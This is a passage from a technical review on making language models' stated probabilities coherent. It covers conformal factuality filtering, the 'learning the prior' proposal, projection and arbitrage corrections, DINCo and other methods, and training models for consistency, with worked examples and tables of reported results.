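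Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) later applied a similar approach to science problems in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, regenerating a step when a checker rejected it. They report that 91.7% of outputs were scientifically valid at a target of 90%. Accuracy on a physics benchmark was 50.1%, against 49.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so their claim to outperform it substantially is not convincing.

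*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses uncertainty instead of confidence, and scores a long answer by the largest uncertainty threshold at which every retained claim is correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies answers that draw on several rounds of document search, and points out that a stricter target can leave few claims or none. An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

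*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore measures how often filtered answers are non-empty and whether they still contain enough information to answer the question. High factuality sometimes came with low usefulness. Filtering was also unreliable when new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the search returned distracting documents. This is a serious limitation because the guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration. Small entailment models scored claims better than language models did, using much less computation.

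### Learning the prior

In 2020, Paul Christiano proposed *learning the prior*, an AI safety method for training models to make predictions that people can't check. The method requires a single probability for a very long list of claims. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

In her example, people have labelled photos of dogs, and every husky in them is standing on snow. The task is to label new photos in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky", which works perfectly on the labelled photos. A person would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

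To use this human judgment, a program searches for a text *z* of instructions for labelling dogs. It looks for the text that maximises

$$\log P(z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the labels. The second measures how well someone following the instructions would predict each label $y_i$ from its photo $x_i$. People then use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate their labeling.

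If *z* is a list of claims, the simplest reading of *P*(*z*) is the probability that they are all true. Barnes also allows *z* to represent a distribution over hypotheses, which makes the prior harder to define. The joint probability can be tiny even for a good text. A thousand independent claims at 0.99 have a joint probability of about 0.00004, which has a natural log of about −10. Only comparisons between texts matter, so this low value doesn't rule the text out. If the claims improve the predictions for 10,000 photos by more than 0.001 each on average on the same log scale, they are worth including.

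Redundancy distorts the comparison if the estimate of *P*(*z*) ignores it. Suppose a text describes huskies in five ways that mean the same thing, and the description has a probability of 0.9. The correct penalty is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, but treating the wordings as independent raises it to 0.53. The search would then avoid restatements that might help a reader. Mistaking new claims for restatements is more dangerous, because those claims then add no penalty, and a search through many texts will tend to select texts that benefit from this mistake.

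Merging paraphrases may not solve this, because claims can be close in meaning without being paraphrases. "Huskies look like wolves" is close to "huskies resemble their wolf ancestors", which is close to "huskies descend from wolves that people tamed in the north". Geoffrey Irving has argued that a long text could contain many statements connected like this, with no natural way to divide them into independent groups.

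The length of the text is also a problem. Barnes suggests using other AI systems to find the parts that matter for a given question, for example by having two models debate it in front of a human judge. This is easier for predicting one label than for judging the whole text. Predicting a dog's breed may require only a few lines, but the joint probability of the text is 0 if any group of claims, however far apart, is inconsistent.

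Barnes proposes having people compare two texts instead of stating a probability for each. This helps when the texts are nearly the same. If both contain the claims *S*, and one adds *E* while the other adds *F*, then

$$\frac{P(S \text{ and } E)}{P(S \text{ and } F)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(F \mid S)}.$$

The probability of *S* cancels, so a person choosing between "huskies have pointed ears" and "huskies have floppy ears" needs to consider only the claims in *S* that bear on ears. But a search compares texts that differ in many places, which takes many such judgments. If 200 judgments each have a random error of 0.05 on the log scale, the total is typically off by 0.7, or a factor of two. If the errors all favour the same text, the total is off by 10, or a factor of about 22,000.

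## Correcting incoherent probabilities after they are elicited

Some methods for estimating a joint probability fail when the model's answers contradict each other. The maximum-entropy method, for example, has no solution for the three dinner guests. Asking again may not help, because some contradictions persist under every wording. A user who needs usable probabilities then has to change the ones the model gave.

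The standard way to correct incoherent probabilities is *projection*, which replaces them with the nearest coherent ones. Distance is usually measured by the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "it will rain tomorrow", 0.60 to "it will be windy tomorrow" and 0.65 to both happening. Rain and wind together can't be more probable than wind alone, so the last two numbers are incoherent. Projection moves both to 0.625, the smallest squared change that makes them coherent. The probability of rain stays at 0.70 because it is consistent with the corrected values.

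For more claims, a program can search for weights $w_j$ on the atoms. With the matrix *M* from the dinner example, which records the claims that are true in each atom, it looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(p_i - \sum_j M_{ij} w_j\Big)^2, \quad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

This is a quadratic version of the linear program for arbitrage profit, and standard software solves it when there are few atoms.

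### What the correction guarantees

The next table compares the model's three weather forecasts with the corrected ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each forecast and the truth.

| Outcome | Penalty before | Penalty after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.37250 | 0.37125 | 0.00125 |
| Rain only | 0.87250 | 0.87125 | 0.00125 |
| Wind only | 1.07250 | 1.02125 | 0.05125 |
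| Neither | 1.27250 | 1.27125 | 0.00125 |

The corrected forecasts do better whatever the weather. The smallest reduction, 0.00125, is the squared distance between the two sets of forecasts, 0.025² + 0.025². This follows from the geometry of coherent probabilities, which form a solid with flat sides and an atom at each corner. If *p* is a point outside the solid, *q* the nearest point in it and *v* any corner, the angle at *q* between *p* and *v* is at least a right angle. Hence

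$$\sum_i (v_i - p_i)^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i (v_i - q_i)^2 + \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2.$$

The left side is the old penalty in outcome *v*, and the first sum on the right is the new one.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general theorem for any finite set of claims. It applies to every continuous *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when forecasters report their actual credences. The total penalty is the sum over all the claims. The theorem has two parts:

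- For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent set of forecasts, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.

The scoring rule must be proper. Under a squared penalty, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65, so the honest report is better. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference from the truth, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, which rewards exaggeration. The theorem also fails for that penalty. To beat the original weather forecasts, the three corrected probabilities must add up to more than 1.95 if it is both rainy and windy, and to less than 1.95 if it is neither, so no correction can beat them in both cases.

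The guarantee covers the total penalty, so a single forecast can still get worse. The correction lowers the forecast for both rain and wind from 0.65 to 0.625, which raises its penalty from 0.1225 to 0.1406 on a day with both. The improved forecast for wind offsets this increase. Not every coherent set of probabilities beats the original. Giving 0.1 to all three claims is coherent, but it would do much worse on that day.

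The theorem covers only unconditional claims, so conditional probabilities need separate treatment. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes an extension in which a forecast such as "wind, given rain" incurs a penalty only if it rains. For any bounded, continuous proper scoring rule, a set of forecasts is still coherent exactly when no other set beats it in every outcome. But the correction is harder to compute because the product rule multiplies two probabilities. The coherent sets therefore no longer form a solid with flat sides, and more than one of them may be nearest to the elicited probabilities.

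### The choice of distance

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Denmark will beat Norway" and 0.6 to "Norway will lose to Denmark". Squared distance moves both to the average, 0.75. A common alternative is the binary *KL divergence*,

$$d(q, p) = \sum_i \left[ q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} + (1-q_i)\ln\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i} \right],$$

which measures how much worse *p* would score than *q*, on average, if *q* were correct and the penalty were logarithmic. (The logarithmic penalty is −ln *p* for a true claim and −ln(1 − *p*) for a false one.) Minimising this distance over *q* averages the two answers in log-odds. The log-odds of 0.9 and 0.6 are 2.20 and 0.41, their average is 1.30, and converting back gives 0.79. The order of *q* and *p* in the formula matters, since swapping them would give 0.75 again.

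| Forecasts for the two wordings | Squared penalty, Denmark wins | Squared penalty, Denmark doesn't win | Log penalty, Denmark wins | Log penalty, Denmark doesn't win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.170 | 1.170 | 0.616 | 3.219 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.575 | 2.773 |
| 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.092 | 1.236 | 0.481 | 3.084 |

Each correction lowers the penalty that matches its distance measure, whether or not Denmark wins. But if Denmark doesn't win, the log-odds average has a higher *squared* penalty than the original answers. The guarantee holds only when the distance matches the scoring rule, so a user who will judge the forecasts by Brier score should use squared distance.

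Hess and Levine (2024) also want to use the size of the correction to train probes. Their paper, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, studies distances that add up over claims. It gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set, and a minimum improvement that holds in every outcome. The distance behind arbitrage profit doesn't add up over claims, because it counts only the largest single change. In the weather example, the largest change has to be at least 0.025, but the probability of rain could be anything from 0.675 to 0.725 without raising the largest change above that minimum.

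Log-odds averaging gives extreme answers more influence than plain averaging does. If three wordings get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.999, the plain average is 0.67 and the log-odds average is 0.91. An answer of exactly 1 forces the result to 1, whatever the other wordings got. Giving extreme answers more influence is reasonable if the model is very confident only when it has strong evidence, but it is a bad idea for methods whose scores cluster near 1, as stated numbers did in the tests by Matta and colleagues.

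### Repeated wordings

Hess and Levine also show that a statement gains weight when it appears more than once. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a Danish win and 0.4 to "Denmark will not beat Norway", which implies 0.6 for a win. Squared distance gives a corrected probability of 0.75. If the list contains ten wordings of the first claim, all at 0.9, the correction becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 0.6}{11} \approx 0.87.$$

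The nine added wordings provide no new information about the match, but each one adds a term to the distance. To prevent this, one can first average the probabilities across the wordings of each claim, then count the group as a single term.

Ten answers may still deserve somewhat more weight than one, because averaging reduces random noise, though not shared error. If half the variance of a single answer comes from shared error and half from noise, the average of ten answers has 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 times that variance. The group should then count about 1.8 times as much as a single answer, rather than ten times.

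### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built their ArbitrageForecaster on the same automated bookmaker that they used to measure violations. To forecast one question, it does the following:

1. It generates related questions for a chosen consistency check, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks the underlying model each question separately.
3. It finds the prices that guarantee a trader the largest profit against the model's answers.
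4. It returns the new price of the original question.

When no conditional questions are involved, the prices in step 3 are the coherent probabilities nearest to the elicited ones under the binary KL divergence, and the guaranteed profit equals that distance. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two paraphrases of a claim, the price is 0.79 and the profit is 0.135.

The forecaster's answers can still be inconsistent, because it corrects each question using a different set of related questions. Suppose a claim gets 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The forecaster combines the first two numbers to answer the first wording and the last two to answer the second, so its answers are about 0.55 and 0.65. Applying the method to its own output brings them closer together, but the number of model calls grows quickly with each round. Using all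 ten checks takes 49 calls per question, and four rounds would take 49⁴, or almost six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so they tried only three checks: negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability.

The next table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds of correction. The middle columns give the average guaranteed profit, so lower is better throughout.

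| Correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Product rule | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every correction improved results on the check it targeted. The negation correction reduced negation violations by almost 90%, but violations of the product rule more than doubled, the share of conjunctions that failed the Fréchet bounds check rose from 20% to 65%, and accuracy got worse.

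The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, because the Brier score covers only the original questions, while the theorem's guarantee also covers the related ones. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The correction raises the event to 0.29. If the event doesn't happen, its squared penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.084, while the penalty for the negation falls from 0.16 to 0.084. The total penalty falls, but the answer to the original question gets worse. If GPT-4o-mini was less accurate on negated questions, which are often awkward to read, the correction would have carried part of that error into the original answers.

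Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections don't reliably help on other checks or on accuracy. That is a fair summary of the four versions together, but correcting with the law of total probability reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by 0.012. Some of this gain may have come from combining more answers rather than from making them coherent. A comparison with a forecaster that uses the same number of calls to repeat the original question would help separate these two effects. The researchers propose a similar comparison with a model that considers the related questions before it answers.

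### Dividing confidence among rival answers

Projection needs a list of related claims, and for open questions a model can write the list itself. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) introduced DINCo, which does this, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They suspected that a model that knows little about a topic tends to accept whatever claim is in the prompt. For example, it may give 60% to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" in one session and 60% to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990" in another.

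DINCo has the model generate rival answers, called distractors, and asks for its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the main answer $c_0$ by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\big(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c f(c)\, u(c)\, r(c)\big)}.$$

The weight $u(c)$ prevents double counting. It is one divided by the number of distractors that mean the same as *c*, so three wordings of one answer count a third each. The weight $r(c)$ is close to 1 if the distractor contradicts the main answer and close to 0 if it rewords it. Both weights are computed with an entailment model. Suppose the main answer, 1980, gets 0.8, two wordings of 1990 get 0.6 each, and 1985 gets 0.4. The total is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.8, so the corrected confidence is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. If the total is below 1, the confidence is left unchanged, because the right answer may be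 missing from the list.

Finally, DINCo averages this number with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main answer. The next table gives the calibration error of each component and of the average. "Raw confidence" is the relative probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct.

| Model and questions | Raw confidence | Agreement among samples | Normalized confidence | DINCo |
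|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, short factual questions | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 0.433 | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.076 |

The raw confidence scores were far too high, so any method that lowers them would improve calibration. Normalization also improved their order, which lowering them all by the same factor would not do. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, normalization raised the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one from 0.817 to 0.853, and DINCo raised it to 0.879. Total confidence also tended to be higher on questions that the model got wrong, so the size of the incoherence helps indicate which answers are wrong.

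Removing the entailment weights raised the calibration error of normalized confidence for Qwen3-8B from 0.171 to 0.358, because repeated answers inflated the total. Agreement among 100 samples was less well calibrated than DINCo with five samples and five distractors, so more sampling did not make up for the lack of distractors.

For the smallest Qwen model, normalized confidence alone was better calibrated than DINCo's combination. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's written output, without token probabilities, DINCo had a calibration error of 0.161, lower than that of agreement among samples. But it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.605 compared with 0.750 for agreement among samples.

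Dividing by the total also lacks the guarantee that projection has. Suppose two rival answers get probabilities of 1 and 0.1. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.909 and 0.091, which raises the squared penalty from 0.010 to 0.017 if the first answer is right. Projection would subtract 0.05 from each and lower the penalty to 0.005. Wang and Stengel-Eskin prefer division because they assume that the model's suggestibility multiplies its confidence in every rival answer by about the same factor. If so, division recovers the underlying credences.

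### Choosing yes or no for every claim

Earlier systems corrected yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. In the simplest form, changing an answer adds a penalty that increases with the model's confidence in it, and breaking a logical rule also adds a penalty. A weighted MaxSAT solver then searches for the assignment of true and false with the lowest total penalty.

For example, suppose a model answers yes to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and yes to "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6. If the penalty for changing an answer is its log-odds, the penalties are 2.2 and 0.4. If breaking the rule that no bird is a fish carries a penalty of 5, changing only the second answer to no gives the lowest total penalty.

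The early systems differ mainly in where their rules came from. BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) stored a model's answers about everyday things and used rules that people had prepared. It also showed the model relevant stored answers before asking new questions. ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) used an entailment model to find conflicts among several candidate answers to each question. REFLEX (Kassner et al., 2023) had the language model generate reasons for and against an answer, along with rules linking them. REFLEX made the answers more consistent without lowering overall accuracy.

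These methods are poorly suited to estimating joint probabilities because they return a single assignment of truth values and discard the uncertainty. They can also change answers that were already coherent. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, a model should give 0.999 to each ticket losing. If the solver must also satisfy the rule that exactly one ticket wins, it has to change one of these answers by picking an arbitrary ticket as the winner.

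Later work has moved towards probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite a 2025 method by Hou and colleagues that detects false claims by passing probabilities through a tree of logically related claims. They also cite a finding by Nafar and colleagues that asking for each number in a Bayesian network separately and then normalizing worked better than asking for them all in one prompt.

### Correcting thousands of forecasts

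Long before language models, researchers had the same problem with panels of human experts. The usual way to combine experts is to average them, but this can produce incoherent results even when every expert is coherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example in which the experts answer different questions:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
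|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.75 | 0.60 | no answer | 0.675 |
| *B* | 0.20 | no answer | 0 | 0.10 |
| *A* and *B* | no answer | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

The average for both claims is higher than the average for *B*. The same could happen to a user who asks a model different questions in each of several sessions and averages the answers.

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the *coherent approximation principle*, which is to find the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the individual answers. Here it leaves *A* at 0.675 and gives both *B* and the conjunction 0.15, the average of the four answers about them. If everyone answers the same questions coherently, the method reduces to plain averaging. If each answer is a coherent underlying probability plus random noise of the same size, the result is the most likely value of those underlying probabilities.

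Finding the exact solution is as hard as testing coherence and can require up to 2ⁿ atom weights for *n* basic events. Osherson and Vardi's program used a randomized search that still took many hours for panels of reasonable size. Most events that people forecast combine at most three basic events, so each of these involves at most eight atoms. To handle hundreds of experts and thousands of events, Predd and colleagues repair small overlapping groups of forecasts in turn and repeat until the numbers settle.

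Suppose a model gives 0.50 to Ms Berg winning over 50% of the vote, 0.60 to over 55% and 0.70 to over 60%. These probabilities should never rise. Repairing neighbouring pairs in turn gives:

| Step | Over 50% | Over 55% | Over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Repair the left pair | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| Repair the right pair | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Repair the left pair | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
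| Repair the right pair | 0.588 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| After many steps | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

No step moves the forecasts further from any coherent set of forecasts. Each possible outcome is a coherent set of zeros and ones, so no step can raise the squared penalty in any outcome, and stopping early is safe. The forecasts converge to a set that satisfies every group's constraints, but this set is guaranteed to be the nearest one to the original forecasts only in special cases, such as when all the constraints are equations.

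The method can repair only inconsistencies within a group. If each group were a pair of guests, it would leave the dinner forecasts unchanged. Putting all three guests in one group would fix the forecasts and still require only eight atoms.

Predd and colleagues report that their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than existing tools on several real data sets. Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson later applied a weighted version to nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. One of their schemes gave more weight to people whose own forecasts were closer to coherent.

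### Whether coherence makes forecasts more accurate

Osherson and Vardi found that the coherent approximation was more accurate than the individual members of their panels. This is weak evidence for the value of coherence itself, because a panel's average is usually more accurate than most of its members. The theorem gives a firmer reason to expect an improvement, but the improvement can be negligible.

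For example, projection moves each number in the stock forecast of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 by 0.011. This guarantees that the total squared penalty falls by at least 3 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0004, or about 0.0001 per claim, compared with Brier scores of around 0.2 in that experiment. The actual reduction can be larger, as it was for "wind only" in the weather example, but only in some outcomes.

Projection also leaves coherent answers unchanged, even if they are wrong. When answers are inconsistent, it produces a compromise between them without identifying which is right, and Potash's comparison of direct and decomposed answers gave no general rule about which to trust.

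A wrong constraint can make the forecasts worse. Qwen gave a probability of 0.70 that courts will block restrictions on mail-in ballots and 0.60 that courts will strike them down. These answers are coherent, but a program that treats the two claims as paraphrases would move both to 0.65. If courts do both or neither, this lowers the total squared penalty by 0.005. If they only block the restrictions, it raises the penalty by 0.095. The correction therefore increases the penalty on average if the chance of blocking without striking down is above 5%, and Qwen's answers imply a chance of at least 10%. An entailment model that checks thousands of pairs will make some mistakes like this.

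Correction can also make a good forecast worse if a related forecast is confidently wrong. Suppose a model sensibly gives 0.5 to Ms Berg winning the election, but misreads a poll and gives 0.99 to her winning with over 60% of the vote. Minimizing squared distance moves both probabilities to 0.745, and minimizing KL divergence moves both to 0.91. If she loses, the KL correction reduces the total log penalty from 5.30 to 4.79, as the theorem guarantees, but raises the penalty for the forecast that she will win from 0.69 to 2.39.

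Weights can limit this damage. If a model's direct forecasts have been four times as reliable as its forecasts of vote shares on past questions, multiplying the squared change to the direct forecast by four gives both claims a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.745. The guarantee then applies to the weighted penalty. Setting these weights requires outcomes for similar questions, which are often unavailable for long-range forecasts.

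## Training models to give consistent probabilities

Projection corrects a model's answers without changing the model, so someone has to ask the related questions and redo the calculation for every new forecast. Training could avoid this work by making the model's first answers consistent.

Training needs a number to reduce, called a *loss*, or a reward to increase. Any violated identity can supply one. Suppose a model answers four questions in separate sessions. It gives probability *a* to "Denmark will beat Norway", *a′* to "Norway will lose to Denmark", *d* to "there will be more than three goals, given that Denmark wins", and *c* to "Denmark will win and there will be more than three goals". One possible loss is

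$$L = (a - a')^2 + (c - a\,d)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the paraphrases get the same probability, and the second is zero when the conjunction obeys the product rule. If the model answers *a* = 0.6, *a′* = 0.5, *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Training then adjusts the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which here means lowering *a* and *c* and raising *a′* and *d*. Training changes all four because the loss contains no information about which answer was wrong.

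This works directly when the model computes the probability, as with the relative probability of "True". A number the model writes as text comes from random sampling, so trainers use reinforcement learning instead. The model answers the group of questions many times, each attempt gets a reward of −*L*, and training makes the answers from high-reward attempts more likely. All four answers share one reward, so a good answer can get a low reward because of a bad one in the same group. Averaging over many attempts reduces this problem.

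### Consistent answers can be empty

A model that answers 1 to all four questions, or 0 to all four, has a loss of zero. Adding the negation of one claim to the group would penalize both models, because their answers for the claim and its negation would not add up to 1. But no list of identities can penalize a model that picks one complete outcome, such as a 3–2 win for Denmark, and gives 1 to every claim that is true in it and 0 to every other claim. Those answers are coherent because they put all the probability on that one outcome.

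The loss therefore needs a second part that depends on the truth. If some claims have known outcomes $y_i$, equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, the total loss could be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda L,$$

where λ sets how much consistency matters. If half the claims are true, answering 1 to everything now costs 0.5 per claim, twice as much as answering 0.5 to everything.

With enough outcomes, the first part alone would push the model towards coherence, because the probabilities that minimise it are coherent. The consistency term is more useful for claims without outcomes. If the model learns from past matches that it overrates Denmark, the term extends this correction to paraphrases and conjunctions that nobody has scored.

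Some evidence suggests that training on forecasting outcomes can make a model's probabilities more consistent, even when the training does not target consistency. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on outcomes reduced consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

When there are no known outcomes to train on, trainers can instead penalise the model for moving far from its original answers. This keeps the model from giving the same answer to every question, but it also preserves the original model's errors.

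### Scoring groups of answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of language models occur because training scores each response separately. A model that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses may look reasonable in each conversation. The fault appears only when one compares its answers to users with different opinions.

They propose a *consistency function* that scores a group of questions and answers together. In its simplest form, it gives 0 if the answers are related in the way the questions require and −1 if they aren't. They describe three ways to combine it with an ordinary training loss:

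- A hard constraint allows only models whose answers are consistent.
- A soft constraint adds a weighted penalty, like λ*L* above.
- *Posterior regularisation* finds the nearest distribution over answers that satisfies the constraint and trains the model towards it, which amounts to using a projection as the training target.

The ordinary loss is meant to prevent trivial solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. Pres and colleagues support their proposal with case studies that fit existing methods into this scheme, not with a new training experiment. They hope that a model trained on a few kinds of consistency will learn others, much as a model trained on some instructions learns to follow new ones.

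Choosing the function is harder than it looks. For factual questions, they suggest requiring a model to give opposite answers to contradictory statements. That suits their example, where one statement is known to be true. But "Oslo is the capital of Denmark" and "Bergen is the capital of Denmark" are contradictory and both false, so the rule would penalise a model for rejecting both.

Scoring sampled yes-or-no answers for consistency can also remove justified uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a Danish win a credence of 0.6 and answers "yes" 60% of the time under either wording. Its answers in two sessions agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The model would therefore be penalized almost half the time even though its credences are coherent, and it could reduce the penalty only by moving its credence towards 0 or 1. Scoring the stated probabilities avoids this, because the model states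 0.6 both times.

Some training on logical rules has the same bias. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) fine-tuned a language model on a limited set of facts and rules. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rules hold if each fact is independently true with the probability the model gives it. For a rule that *A* entails *B*, this is

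$$-\ln\big(1 - P(A)(1 - P(B))\big).$$

If the model gives 0.6 to both claims, its answers are coherent, but the loss is −ln 0.76 ≈ 0.27 because the calculation treats the claims as independent. It therefore includes a 24% chance that *A* is true and *B* is false, which the rule excludes. The loss reaches zero only if *A* has probability 0 or *B* has probability 1.

This does little harm for settled facts such as "a swallow is a bird", where a probability near 1 is right, but it would reward overconfidence in forecasts. Calanzone and colleagues report that their models were more logically consistent than earlier baselines and that the improvement extended to similar facts outside the training set. Their follow-up paper combines several kinds of logical rule in one loss.

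### Using the arbitrage profit as a penalty

Andrews proposes a single penalty, the arbitrage profit, that covers every consistency requirement on a set of claims. Andrews and Sarkar used the same measure to compare models. When it is zero, the answers pass every other consistency test that could be applied to them.

To apply the penalty, a program generates a set of possible outcomes, such as the combinations of rain in Boston, rain in New York and an hour of sun in Boston. It builds claims from these outcomes, which determine how the claims are related, so it doesn't have to infer those relations from ordinary text. The model then gives a probability for each claim, and a linear program computes the profit. Andrews recommends giving the model one role throughout, such as weather forecaster, because answers in different roles need not agree. He also suggests including several wordings of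 each claim and using a second model to find questions on which the first does badly.

The trader's best bets also determine how training would change the answers. If the trader's stake on claim *i* is $b_i$, the trader's profit changes at a rate of $-b_i$ as the model's probability for that claim rises. For the three dinner guests, the trader bets against each guest and on each pair, so training to reduce this profit would lower the probabilities for single guests and raise those for pairs. A claim on which the trader places no bet gets no training signal in that step, even if its probability is inconsistent with others. Training to reduce the squared distance to the nearest coherent probabilities instead would correct several separate inconsistencies at once.

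Andrews ran no experiments. He extends the idea from probabilities to choices by proposing similar penalties for purchases and investments that no stable set of preferences could explain. He warns that a model could pass all of these tests and still have terrible goals.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the same linear program to compute a reward for a whole set of answers, since an exact calculation may be less noisy than a learned reward model. They are optimistic because incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all the events in one prompt. A model that learned to reason through related events before answering might do as well in separate sessions, but they have not tried to train one.

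### Two training experiments

In an early experiment, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small versions of Google's T5 language model on synthetic texts about an artificial world and measured their degrees of belief. These were inconsistent at first, but gradually became more coherent as the models continued training on texts they had generated themselves. This shows that a model can become more coherent without new outside information. But it is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text, which contains far more kinds of claims and many contradictions.

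In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, repeating each question many times in one prompt where the model could see its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the model's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. Its current probability for an option should equal the average of its probabilities for that option after the next answer, which is called the *martingale property*.

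Suppose a model first gives option C a probability of 0.5. On the next answer, it gives C a probability of 0.8 if it has just written C and 0.4 if it has just written something else. The average is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the probability of C drifts upwards by 0.1. On one test question, most of Llama-3.1-8B's drift happened within the first five answers, and the average probabilities then stabilized.

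The training method uses the later, more stable probabilities as a target for the earlier ones. If $\hat p_k(x)$ is the estimated probability that the *k*-th next answer will be *x*, the loss for two steps *j* < *k* is

$$-\sum_x \hat p_k(x)\,\ln \hat p_j(x).$$

The method holds the later probabilities fixed when computing weight updates, so that the earlier ones move towards them. It does not need correct answers. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Drift fell sharply for both models, including on two other tests, AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU.

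The effect on accuracy and calibration was less clear. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained five answers the model had given to the ordinary question, which reduces drift even without training. The log penalty is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct option.

| Test and measure | One direct answer | Repeated answers, before training | Repeated answers, after training |
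|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, calibration error | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| CommonsenseQA, log penalty | 3.04 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| AI2-ARC, accuracy | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| AI2-ARC, calibration error | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| AI2-ARC, log penalty | 2.45 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| TinyMMLU, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| TinyMMLU, calibration error | 0.246 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
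| TinyMMLU, log penalty | 5.49 | 1.07 | 1.27 |

Accuracy barely changed. The trained model was better calibrated than a direct answer on all three tests, but much of the gain in the log penalty came from the repeated-answer prompt alone. Training raised this penalty on the two tests that did not supply the training data. Confident errors dominate the log penalty, so the trained model may have made more of them on those tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures before training are based on frequencies in a long series of answers, while those after training are based on the model's probabilities for a single answer.

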